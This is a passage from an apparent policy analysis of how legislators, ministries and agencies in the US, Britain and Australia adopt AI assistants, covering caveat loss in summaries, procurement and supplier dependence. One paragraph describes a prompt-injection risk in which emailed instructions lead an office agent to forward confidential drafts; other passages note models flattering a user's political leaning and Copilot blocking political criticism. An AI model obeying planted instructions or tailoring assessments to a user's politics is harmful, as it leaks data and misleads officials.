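If four stages each keep 90% of the caveats, only about 66% reach the minister, even though everyone in the chain was reasonably careful. For nine in ten to get through, each stage would have to keep about 97.4%. A careless summary that keeps only 70% would lower the share to about 51%, even if the other three stages still kept 90%. Adding a fifth stage at 90%, such as a one-page version to read in the car, would reduce the original 66% to 59%. Offices will probably produce more of these extra summaries, because assistants can write them with almost no effort from staff.

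The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration. The multiplication also assumes independence, meaning that a caveat that has survived one stage is no more or less likely than any other to survive the next. This is unlikely to be true, because everyone will tend to keep a warning that the whole study may be wrong, whereas a remark about missing data from small shops is easy to leave out at every stage.

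Suppose half the caveats are sturdy, and each stage keeps 99% of them, while the other half are fragile, and each stage keeps 81%. A stage given all the caveats would still keep 90% on average. After four stages, 96% of the sturdy caveats survive but only 43% of the fragile ones, or about 70% overall. That total is slightly higher than if each stage dropped caveats independently of the others, but the losses now fall mostly on the fragile caveats.

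In the extreme case, every stage of the chain uses the same model, which always keeps the same 90% of caveats and drops the other 10%. The first stage removes that 10% and the later stages remove nothing more, so 90% reach the minister, which looks like a large improvement on 66%.

The drawback appears when the minister asks for a second opinion. Suppose the Treasury prepares its own paper from the same evidence, through its own four stages. If all the losses are independent, each paper lacks a given caveat with probability 0.34, and both lack it with probability 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12. The minister therefore sees 88% of the caveats across the two papers, compared with 66% in one alone. If both departments rely on the same model with the same habits, the second paper lacks the same caveats as the first, and the minister still sees only 90% of them after reading both.

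In practice, models are less consistent than this, and different prompts produce different summaries. Offices are also less independent than the first calculation assumes, even without AI, because civil servants in the same department have similar training, know what the minister dislikes and work to the same page limit.

People also lose caveats when they summarise, sometimes disastrously, as happened with the doubts about Curveball before the Iraq war. If an assistant kept each caveat with probability 0.95 every time it summarised, about 81% of caveats would survive four rounds, compared with about 66% if people kept each one with probability 0.9. The useful comparison is therefore between the assistant and tired people working to a deadline, and a department could make it quite cheaply. It could have staff and a current model summarise the sources of old submissions to the same length,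 choosing sources with known caveats, and ask reviewers who don't know which summaries are which to count the caveats left in each. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

Such a test would miss one advantage of human summaries, which is that the writer remembers some of what the summary leaves out. If a civil servant has read a forty-page study and summarised it in a page, and the minister asks whether the 8% includes small shops, the civil servant may know the answer, or at least know that the study discussed it. If an assistant wrote the page and the civil servant read only that, nobody at the meeting will know. Someone can go back to the assistant with the question, but only if the minister thinks to ask it.

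The calculation also assumes that lost caveats are never restored, but someone who returns to the sources can restore them. Suppose the person clearing the paper recovers half of the caveats lost in the first three stages this way. Those stages keep about 73% of the caveats, and clearance keeps nine-tenths of these, or 66% of the original number. Recovering half of the missing 27% adds almost 14 points, for a total of about 79%. If assistants save officials time, as their suppliers promise, reading some of the original documents before clearing a paper would be a good use of that time.

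## AI use by legislators and their staff

A legislator usually has only a small team of aides, who may have to read a bill, answer letters about it and write a speech on it in the same week. Because the team is small, its work gets less review than a minister's paper, which passes through a department before anyone signs it. An aide who pastes in text from an AI assistant may be the last person to look at it before the legislator relies on it or the public sees it.

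### What legislative offices hand over

Legislative offices answer letters from constituents, summarise bills, and draft amendments, speeches and press releases. They also prepare questions for ministers in parliamentary systems and for hearing witnesses in the US Congress. An AI assistant can produce a passable first draft of any of these.

In 2023, offices in the US House of Representatives told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that they used ChatGPT to draft press documents and replies to constituents, and to summarise long texts. By August 2026, staff were also using AI to sort mail, draft amendments and prepare for hearings, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The story was based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. One Republican aide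 said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions for them.

The choice of witnesses matters because members learn much of what they know about a subject from them. A model asked for experts on rural hospitals will probably name people who appear often in its training text, and overlook a good hospital manager nobody has written about. Staff also favour people they have heard of, but those people vary from office to office. If offices ask the same model, they may all get similar lists.

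AI tools are attractive to offices with small staffs. Sydney Broome, 22, is the only press secretary for Cleo Fields, a Democratic representative from Louisiana, and told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. Before a public meeting in a city she didn't know well, she asked Claude for the local television stations, newspapers and reporters, then phoned each one. If Claude had given her a wrong name, she would have wasted one phone call. She does not use Claude to write anything in Fields's name.

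Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff. She uses AI for policy research, constituents' email, speeches and writing legislation, so she alone prepares and checks the work. She said she can now tell when a colleague's speech "was very clearly written by AI".

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's shared research staff, writes nonpartisan summaries of bills and has a backlog of thousands, according to Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. The service has tested AI on summaries for years. The acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees the service, requested $5.4 million for an AI platform but said the service could not tolerate a single hallucination or bad citation.

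Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive platform would go unused. She is right that no system can meet it, and human analysts don't either. But the Librarian also has a point, because offices in both parties treat the service's summaries as neutral, and one mistake could mislead all of them. The service could publish labelled machine summaries of bills that are unlikely to advance and reserve its analysts for bills about to get a vote.

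Some aides have built their own AI tools. Zachary Florman, communications director for a Democratic representative from California, built a bot in his spare time with his own subscription to Google's Gemini. According to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026), it finds bills about to reach the House floor, summarises them, and lists arguments for and against, with page numbers so that users can check its work. Friends in other offices asked for access, so he turned it into a website. The page numbers are a sensible precaution, but nobody in authority chose to have every office that uses the site start from the same model's summary and list of arguments.

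### From 40 licences to 6,000

The House's digital service had obtained 40 licences for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, by April 2023. A trial began that month, and Clocker (2024) told a House committee that its first phase involved more than 200 staff from about 150 offices. Participants received free licences in return for regular reports on what worked and what failed.

The first restrictions followed in June. In *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, the House's chief administrative officer, Szpindor (2023), told staff that they could experiment only with ChatGPT Plus and could not make it part of their regular work. They could paste in only text that was already public, and had to turn on privacy settings that were off by default.

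Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, objected that if ChatGPT was not a security threat, each office should decide how to use it. Members run their own offices, and administrators know more about security than about speechwriting. But a limit on regular use also affects people outside the office, such as constituents who receive machine-written replies. In early 2024, the House's standards for such letters did not require members to disclose AI-generated text, according to the Committee on House Administration, which said a review had begun.

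In March 2024 Szpindor's office blocked Microsoft's Copilot on all House Windows devices. The guidance, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), warned that Copilot might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Within a week Szpindor announced a review of a version built for government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). Better security addresses the concern about data, but it does not make Copilot's answers more accurate or less slanted.

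The House then moved from restricting AI to encouraging its use. Its rules for the Congress that began in January 2025, reproduced in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, called for exploring AI to "enhance decision-making capabilities for House staff". That summer the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and offices could sign up from January 2026. Microsoft began delivering the official training in February. By August about half the licences were in use, and the House had extended the deal.

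The Senate took longer to allow chatbots for official work. In 2023 it permitted three, with tight limits. In October 2025 it adopted a framework with one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data, Wilson told FedScoop for *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. A March 2026 memo approved the first three tools for use with official Senate data. The memo, reproduced in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, gives every Senate employee free use of Copilot Chat and one free licence for either Gemini Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise. It recommends Copilot for "talking points and briefing material", among other things. In April 2026 the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its computers, requested $2.8 million for licences in the 2027 budget year.

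| Date | Chamber | Tools | Permitted use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | House | ChatGPT Plus | Experiments with non-sensitive data | Szpindor |
| 2023 | Senate | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Bing chat | Research and evaluation, or non-sensitive data | FedScoop |
| March 2026 | Senate | Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat, ChatGPT Enterprise | Routine work with official Senate data | 404 Media |
| August 2026 | House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Official work, without constituents' information or other sensitive material | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

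### Why agentic tools stayed out of the Senate

An agentic tool takes actions by itself, such as opening files or sending messages. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, states that in September 2026 Senate offices still had no authorisation for the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) attributes this to a rule against tools that can reach Senate drives, email and chats independently. But the rule Chen quotes closely resembles a passage in the March memo that only reassures staff that Copilot Chat does not search those places on its own. The Senate's official reason is therefore uncertain.

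AI agents pose a greater security risk to legislative offices than ordinary chatbots do. Anyone can email a senator, and a stranger could include instructions meant for the assistant. If an aide pastes that email into an ordinary chatbot, the worst likely result is a bad summary. An agent that can also open the office's files and send mail might forward a confidential draft to the stranger.

The explanation may also be slow reviews. Chen reports that some agentic tools were still under evaluation, and in April the Senate's cybersecurity team was already assessing about 40 AI tools. Wilson testified that House reviews often take more than a year and that some requests never receive a formal response.

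Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR that lawmakers often write rules for technology they have never used. Bernie Sanders, one of the Senate's harshest critics of AI, made a similar point about chatbots after recording a conversation with Claude. He said people can't understand the subject without getting "a sense of what the technology is about" (VTDigger, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI*, 2026). But senators could watch an agent work on a test computer without giving it access to their own email.

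A restriction on official systems also does not cover personal accounts. One Republican aide told the Post that he had exported all his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account. He said Claude built a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including which pitches they had accepted, and updates it after each new conversation. He was not sure what the rules allow.

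### Rules that few staff know

House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation, make personnel decisions or generate deepfakes. They may ask a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent, but only without identifying the constituent. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and a former senior House aide described "a free-for-all". Someone who breaks the rules could in theory lose their job or go to prison, but nobody the Post asked could name a staffer whom either chamber had formally disciplined.

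Much therefore depends on the individual member. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI?*, a POPVOX trainer said that some members have banned AI from their offices. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, allows her staff to use AI to improve their work but not to generate final products such as speeches. She requires training and holds unannounced spot checks. The checks are probably the most useful part, since a rule against AI-written speeches is hard to enforce unless someone checks earlier drafts.

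Outsiders can see very little of how legislators and their staff use AI. Neither chamber of Congress publishes a list of approved tools. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* found no payments to OpenAI, Anthropic or several other AI suppliers in Senate spending data from October 2024 to March 2026, but warned that this does not rule out Senate use of their products. The House's figure of roughly 3,000 Copilot licences in use is more informative, but it does not show how many users ask about policy rather than tidy up emails.

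The House's Copilot also blocks criticism of parties, politicians and political groups, a restriction that staff notice quickly. A POPVOX employee who commented on Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* had heard from staff that its filters "occasionally" block political output, so the restriction may not apply every time. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the House chose this setting. It may be meant to stop staff from using an official tool for campaigning.

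This is a small example of control, in which one setting affects what an assistant will write for thousands of legislative staff. Although the setting is the same for every party, it may restrict the opposition more, because criticising the government is a large part of its job. The harm is limited because the aide sees the refusal and can write the criticism without Copilot or use another chatbot. A setting that made Copilot soften criticism would be harder to notice.

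Keeping Pace, a POPVOX newsletter, advises staff to tell an assistant where they work and whom they represent, because the answers may improve. This is sound advice for a letter about a local bridge, but on a contested bill, an aide who says she works for a conservative Republican may get an answer fitted to that description. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, several models went along with a user's leaning. The aide could leave out the party when she wants an assessment of the bill's merits and include it when she needs a speech.

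### Tuberville's drives and Luna's amendment

Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, talks to ChatGPT on long drives across his state. He asks it about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes that mainly serve older and poorer Americans, and listens to its answers. He told the Post that it was like talking to an expert, and that although you can't know whether it is completely correct, it puts you "on the right path".

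Asking an AI assistant questions is a reasonable way for a senator to spend a drive, but someone who can't tell whether the answer is right can't tell whether the path is right either, and a driver can't safely open a citation. His staff may never hear the mistake. An aide can correct a wrong figure in a speech, but not something the senator learned in the car and never mentioned. It would help if he told his health policy aide what he had learned when he arrived. The Post does not report that any answer affected a vote.

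Mike Flood, a Republican representative from Nebraska, used a chatbot while working on a housing bill that passed in 2026. He asked it where private equity firms were buying family homes. His staff could check the answer against property records. But if the chatbot left out a region because few journalists had written about it, Flood would not have noticed unless he already knew about the purchases there.

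In the best-known congressional case, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill in summer 2026 with a summary that a staffer had copied from a chatbot. The summary's first line was garbled and included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:", which became part of the public record. When a screenshot spread online, Luna wrote that it was "not a shocker" and that "most staff use it."

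The staffer had broken no House rule, and there is no evidence that Claude wrote the amendment. But it seems nobody read even the first line of the summary before filing it, so probably nobody compared the rest with the amendment. Members had filed hundreds of amendments to the same bill, and a busy colleague would know most of them only from their summaries. If Claude had described the amendment wrongly in clean prose, there would have been no screenshot to alert that colleague.

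Luna also said that she prefers Grok, while her staffer prefers Claude. Grok is not among the approved tools that the Post and Roll Call name. One office may therefore use models from several companies, including some the House did not approve, so the official list is a poor guide to whose models members and their staff use.

### A test on Romanian bills

These cases show how legislators use assistants but not how good the advice is. Lucau and Voicu examined part of that question by having six models try to reproduce the official memoranda behind 15 Romanian legislative changes. Each model made five attempts at every memorandum, for a total of 450 texts.

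The language model acting as judge gave each text three scores from 1 to 5. Coverage measures whether the text includes the official arguments. Factual alignment measures whether its facts, statistics and legal references agree with the original. Closeness measures its overall similarity to the original.

| Model | Closeness | Coverage | Factual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
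| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Claude Haiku has the highest closeness score but the largest gap between coverage and facts. It made the right kinds of argument but supported them with wrong dates and nonexistent article numbers. This is awkward for a legislator because the argument sounds right to anyone with a general knowledge of the subject, and only someone who looks up the article will find the mistake. All six models are older than the best available by late 2026, so current assistants may make fewer such errors.

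The scores need some caution because the judge tended to give longer texts higher marks, with a correlation of 0.56, and the three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. The longer texts may have been better, or the judge may have rewarded length itself. The judge also never gave a score below 3. Each model's 75 texts cover only 15 changes, so they are much weaker evidence than texts on 75 different laws would be.

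The models' weakness on politically unusual proposals barely shows in the scores. Changes that carried out EU directives or amended procedures averaged 4.53 for closeness, while one that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. Because 3.93 is still a respectable score, an office that used a second model to check the first could easily see it and proceed.

High agreement shows that a model can often reconstruct the official case for a law from its text. That would help a new member who wants to know what a bill's supporters will say. The agreement may partly reflect memorization, because the memoranda were on public websites and some could have been in the models' training data.

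Agreement with a memorandum does not show that the law is wise, or even that the official reasons were the real ones. A memorandum is a public justification, and its drafters have little reason to mention that a coalition partner demanded the bill. A model that guessed this correctly would lose marks. Opposition legislators also need the objections to a bill, which the models did not have to supply.

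Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main danger for legislators is a model's ignorance of local context, not a stable political bias. Their results support the concern about ignorance, but none of their three scores measures political bias, so the comparison between the two dangers is weak. A parliament could test for bias by asking several models for the best case for and against the same bills, then having members from opposing parties mark both cases without knowing which model wrote them. If one model consistently made a stronger case against business regulation than for it, and the other models didn't, that model's users would have reason to suspect bias.

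## Government-wide deployments and their suppliers

The US House let each office decide whether to take a share of its 6,000 Copilot licences. The Pentagon's AI platform is open to three million people, and a single agreement with OpenAI covers public servants at every level of American government. In these two cases, a central office picks the products, and the aides who draft submissions use what it provides.

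### Who controls each layer

A ministry that wants an AI assistant for all its staff first needs a contract. A central purchasing body has often already agreed the price and terms with the supplier, so the ministry decides only whether to join that agreement.

Contract terms can affect an assistant's answers as well as its price. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, issued a standard AI clause that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and that the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy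 & Technology thought the clause was much better than earlier drafts, but said an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

The next layer is hosting. Whoever runs the model on their computers can keep logs or switch it off. Governments usually insist on a certified environment. The US military grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Such certificates cover data security, not the quality of the model's answers. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) points out that even the security checks have a weakness, because cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who check their claims for the US government.

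The ministry's own technical staff have most control over the third layer, the connection to internal documents. They decide which collections the assistant can search and who may open which documents. If they connect the current evidence library but leave out the archive of old submissions, the assistant may recommend a drinks tax without mentioning that the last government studied one and rejected it.

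Default settings determine which model opens first, whether web search is on and what standing instructions the model receives. The supplier sets the defaults, the ministry's administrators can change some of them, and most users never check them. Outsiders often can't tell who made a particular choice, as with the House's Copilot and its refusal to criticise politicians.

A government can therefore choose a model, decide where it runs, connect it to files and adjust its settings. In most of these deployments, however, the developer still controls the model's training, and the government has to accept the results or buy something else.

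### From one dollar to a meter

GSA negotiates AI purchases through OneGov, a programme that treats the whole federal government as one customer. In August 2025 it announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for a "nominal fee of $1" (GSA, 2025). Later news reports differ on whether this meant $1 per agency or $1 per user, but even $1 for each of about 3.5 million federal employees would total only $3.5 million. OpenAI charged $1 per agency, and Google charged $0.47.

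The companies hoped that low prices would lead to wide uptake, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). This is a normal way to sell software, and it works because people build habits and procedures around a product, which makes it inconvenient to give up when the price rises.

Prices rose in autumn 2026. Under an agreement that runs to the end of 2028, agencies pay OpenAI half the usual rate for the tokens they use, and OpenAI waives its licence fee of $15 per user per month. Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that over a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. OpenAI says the new agreement extends access to about 23 million people, because state, local and tribal governments can also use it.

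Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase. Google's price of $0.47 was due to expire on 15 November, and as of late October nobody had announced a replacement (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

Metered prices are fairer to agencies that use little, but they make budgets hard to plan. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost. For example, if an agency has 9,000 staff who each use $2 worth of tokens a month and 1,000 who each use $100 worth, its monthly bill is $118,000, and the heavy users account for about 85% of it. If the heavy users alone double their use, the bill rises to $218,000.

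An agency in that position will look for savings, and an easy one is to move routine summarising to a cheaper model. That model may be good enough, but the switch could change which caveats appear in the summaries, and the official who reads them would probably not hear about it.

GSA says OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools. The AI savings come to $400 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees. If GSA measured the savings against the suppliers' list prices, much of that is money agencies would not have spent anyway, since few would have bought full-price licences for everyone.

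GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, where agencies can use models from several companies. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free place to experiment. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). The shared platform gives the government a layer it controls between staff and suppliers, so GSA can add or remove a model for every agency at once.

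### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its AI platform for service members, civilian employees and contractors, in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The military's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration, which includes the kind of text that ends up in a briefing.

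The reported user figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, are inconsistent. In June 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users. In September, a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Unless daily use had fallen sharply over the summer, the June figure probably counted everyone who had ever logged in. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than his total, so he may have been using older data.

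The figure of half a million regular users, about a sixth of the workforce, is the most useful of these numbers because it excludes people who tried the platform only once. It doesn't show how many regular users were preparing advice for a commander and how many were filling in travel forms.

The order in which the models arrived also matters. For almost nine months, Google's Gemini was the only major commercial model on the platform, and over a million people used the platform in that time. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Three suppliers are better than one for that purpose, but staff who have spent months using Gemini may have little reason to try the other two suppliers' models.

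Before GenAI.mil, the department relied on what Mazol called "homebrew, bespoke models", some from the Air Force's research laboratory. Roughly 80,000 people used generative AI at that time. The growth in use since then suggests that staff prefer commercial products, although the Pentagon also promoted those products heavily and the models improved.

Mazol said the department would extend commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks. The chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship could already draw on classified intelligence. If more analysts get chatbots like this, more reports will contain conclusions that few readers can check, because a model drew them from secret sources.

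### British and Australian tools

Britain has built more of its own tools. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes several from the government's AI incubator, including Minute, which transcribes meetings, and Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. Consult belongs to a suite named Humphrey after the civil servant who manipulates his minister in the television comedy *Yes Minister*.

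Consult would do the first job in the drinks-tax example, grouping the 2,000 responses into themes. It runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. British officials control the interface, the instructions and how staff check the themes, all of which matter. But OpenAI trained the model that assigns a complaint about corner shops to "cost to business" or to the catch-all "other".

A tool's list of suppliers may not reveal whose model it uses, so it may not identify everyone who could influence the tool's text. The official record for the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a tool for government communications staff, lists Westminster Heritage Limited, Numswork, Mondo Rosso and Happysoft as the outside suppliers, none of which is a major AI developer.

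Britain also has direct agreements with AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Peter Kyle ran when he consulted ChatGPT, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, and the government has another with OpenAI. The Ministry of Justice reached its own agreement to give civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise, according to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice's OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI*. The agreement includes the option to store data in Britain, which helps with privacy, but OpenAI still trains the model and could withdraw it.

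Officials at the science department told Privacy International that such partnerships are "collaborations" and not "procurement", because the government intends to develop the tools further rather than use them off the shelf. The distinction matters because procurement normally involves competing bids and a published contract, whereas a memorandum can be vague about what each side receives. If a collaboration leaves thousands of civil servants dependent on one company's model, the government has in effect chosen a supplier without a competition.

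Microsoft bundled Copilot into British departments' existing Office subscriptions for roughly 6% more, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. A senior official, quoted under the pseudonym David Black, complained that much of the demand for AI came from "tech companies that need something to upsell" and that there was little good evidence that Copilot was worth the cost. Bundling makes such evidence less likely to matter, because a department that already depends on Office doesn't decide separately whether to buy Copilot.

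Even the tools that Britain builds itself mostly run on foreign infrastructure. According to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026), nearly every British public body depends on the large American cloud companies. Replacing GPT-4o with a British model would therefore end the dependence on an American model, but probably not the dependence on American cloud companies.

Australia combines a shared government service with commercial products. Its Department of Social Services uses GovAI Multi-Model, several versions of Copilot and the transcription tool Otter AI, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The tracker follows changes in agencies' public statements on AI, and Claude Sonnet 5 writes its summaries. Staff use the tools to summarise documents and to work on transcripts of Senate Estimates, hearings where senators question officials about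 spending. The department prohibits uses it has not approved and says a person checks every output. It does not name the models GovAI uses.

| Country | Tool | Underlying model | Host or operator | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ChatGPT through OneGov | OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI or a cloud marketplace | Over 1 million government employees with access |
| United States | USAi | Models from several companies | GSA | Federal agencies that pay for it |
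| United States | GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | The Pentagon, at Impact Level 5 | 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Consult | GPT-4o | The government's AI incubator | Teams that run public consultations |
| United Kingdom | ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI's models | OpenAI, with optional storage in Britain | Ministry of Justice civil servants |
| Australia | GovAI Multi-Model | Not named | The government's GovAI service | Includes the Department of Social Services |

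OpenAI's models appear in at least four of the six rows, and in at least five if USAi includes them. The table is too small to give market shares, and its reach figures count different things. It does show that a tool can have a government name and a government operator but use a private company's model.

### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 President Trump ordered most American government agencies to immediately stop using technology from Anthropic, one of the government's suppliers, and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military systems, PBS reported. Anthropic had refused to drop its demand for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had insisted on using it for any lawful purpose.

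Agencies responded quickly. On 27 February GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its main catalogue of approved suppliers, and an official announced the end of the $1 agreement. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December. According to FedScoop, its deputy chief AI officer emailed staff that the department was disabling Claude but would preserve their history.

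By the following Monday the State Department and the Treasury had also stopped using Anthropic's Claude. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reports that agencies were switching to rivals such as OpenAI. The affected work ranged from coding help to automated office procedures. FedScoop found that some agencies replaced Claude, while others dropped it without a replacement.

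On 26 March a federal court in California paused the order. GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's previous status, 27 days after removing it. In August the same court ruled that the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). A few days later, GenAI.mil added ChatGPT and Grok but not Claude. Civilian agencies were more receptive to Anthropic. By October the health department, which had switched Claude off in the spring, had made a sole-source award (one without competing bids) to Anthropic.

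In a second interruption, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain could not rely on its allies and should build more of its own technology. A British minister could lose a tool because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, in which the minister has no say.

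In both cases a government stopped the supply, although the company wanted to continue. This complicates the worry that suppliers will use governments' dependence on them to gain influence. Whole departments used Anthropic's product, but the company still could not make the Pentagon accept its conditions. Instead, the government used its power as a customer to pressure the company. A less stubborn supplier, or one with more to lose, might have changed its terms, or even its model, to keep the business.

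The episode also shows that switching suppliers is much harder for some uses of AI than for others. Agencies could replace a chat assistant within days because rival products work in a similar way. The Pentagon got six months to switch because Claude was built into its systems. Most office use is still through chat, but Pentagon staff had already created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. Switching will take longer as offices connect assistants to their files and procedures.

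After a fast switch from Claude to ChatGPT, a team that has spent three months learning where Claude's summaries go wrong will know much less about where ChatGPT's do. Instructions the team wrote for Claude may also work badly with ChatGPT. Staff should check more of the output for the first few weeks after a change, which is hard to arrange when they learn of the change by email on a Friday night.

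Shortages of computing capacity, as well as political disputes, can threaten supply. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that an industry-wide shortage scared him. He wanted the department to match the size of the model to the task. If capacity runs short, officials may get slower answers or answers from a smaller model.

### Why governments buy from large suppliers anyway

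Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued for buying centrally on practical grounds (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He said that without a shared platform, each agency spends months on security approval, runs its own small trial and solves the same problems as other agencies, and that the models have changed by the time it finishes. GSA offers to do this "boring work" once for everyone.

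Governments also have good reasons to buy the models from large companies. Few governments could train one as capable, and a worse model makes more mistakes in the papers that officials read. A large customer can also bargain for discounts and for limits on how the supplier uses its data. And if a department offers staff no assistant, or a poor one, some of them will use personal accounts, as the congressional aide did with years of text messages. An official assistant at least gives the department a chance to set rules and keep records.

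Critics object first to the price. Dudley compares the AI offers with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the US government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and concludes that such offers carry costs later. The move from $1 to metered billing partly supports her, but agencies still get large discounts and can leave without paying a penalty for unused licences. Her argument is stronger when applied to the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding procedures, which no contract mentions.

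A second objection is that ministers cannot regulate AI companies effectively while "baking them into" the government's inner workings, as one critic says in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. Governments do regulate other companies they buy from, such as banks and drug makers, but a minister deciding whether to fine a drug company does not usually use that company's product to summarise the case. An office that works on AI regulation could reasonably use a model from a company with less at stake in the decision, or handle that file without one.

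The same critic wanted the government to keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes. The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti recalled the Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted British post office operators because of errors in an accounting system that the authorities trusted. Both concerns would apply equally to a model the government built itself. The government would control the training, but officials could still believe a wrong answer.

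Buying from several suppliers meets some of these objections at a modest cost. It gives the government an alternative when a company raises its prices or a product is withdrawn because of a court case, although different models can still make the same mistakes. It works only if staff can switch in practice, which a department could test by turning off its main assistant for a day, without warning, and noting which papers arrive late.

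## What the evaluations of government pilots measured

Several governments tried AI assistants on a few hundred or a few thousand staff before offering them more widely, and published evaluations. The evaluators mostly asked users how much time they had saved and whether they liked the tool. Officials and suppliers quote the time savings to support larger purchases, but the evaluations provide much less evidence about whether an assistant changed the advice that reached a minister.

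### The main pilots

In the largest pilot, 12 British public bodies gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 employees in autumn 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey in which they reported the time they saved each day by choosing a band, from under five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, calculated from the middle of each band, with the top band counted as 60 minutes.

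Two of those departments also published their own evaluations, so the three British results partly describe the same people. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the Department for Business and Trade, users kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst marked the work without knowing who had used Copilot.

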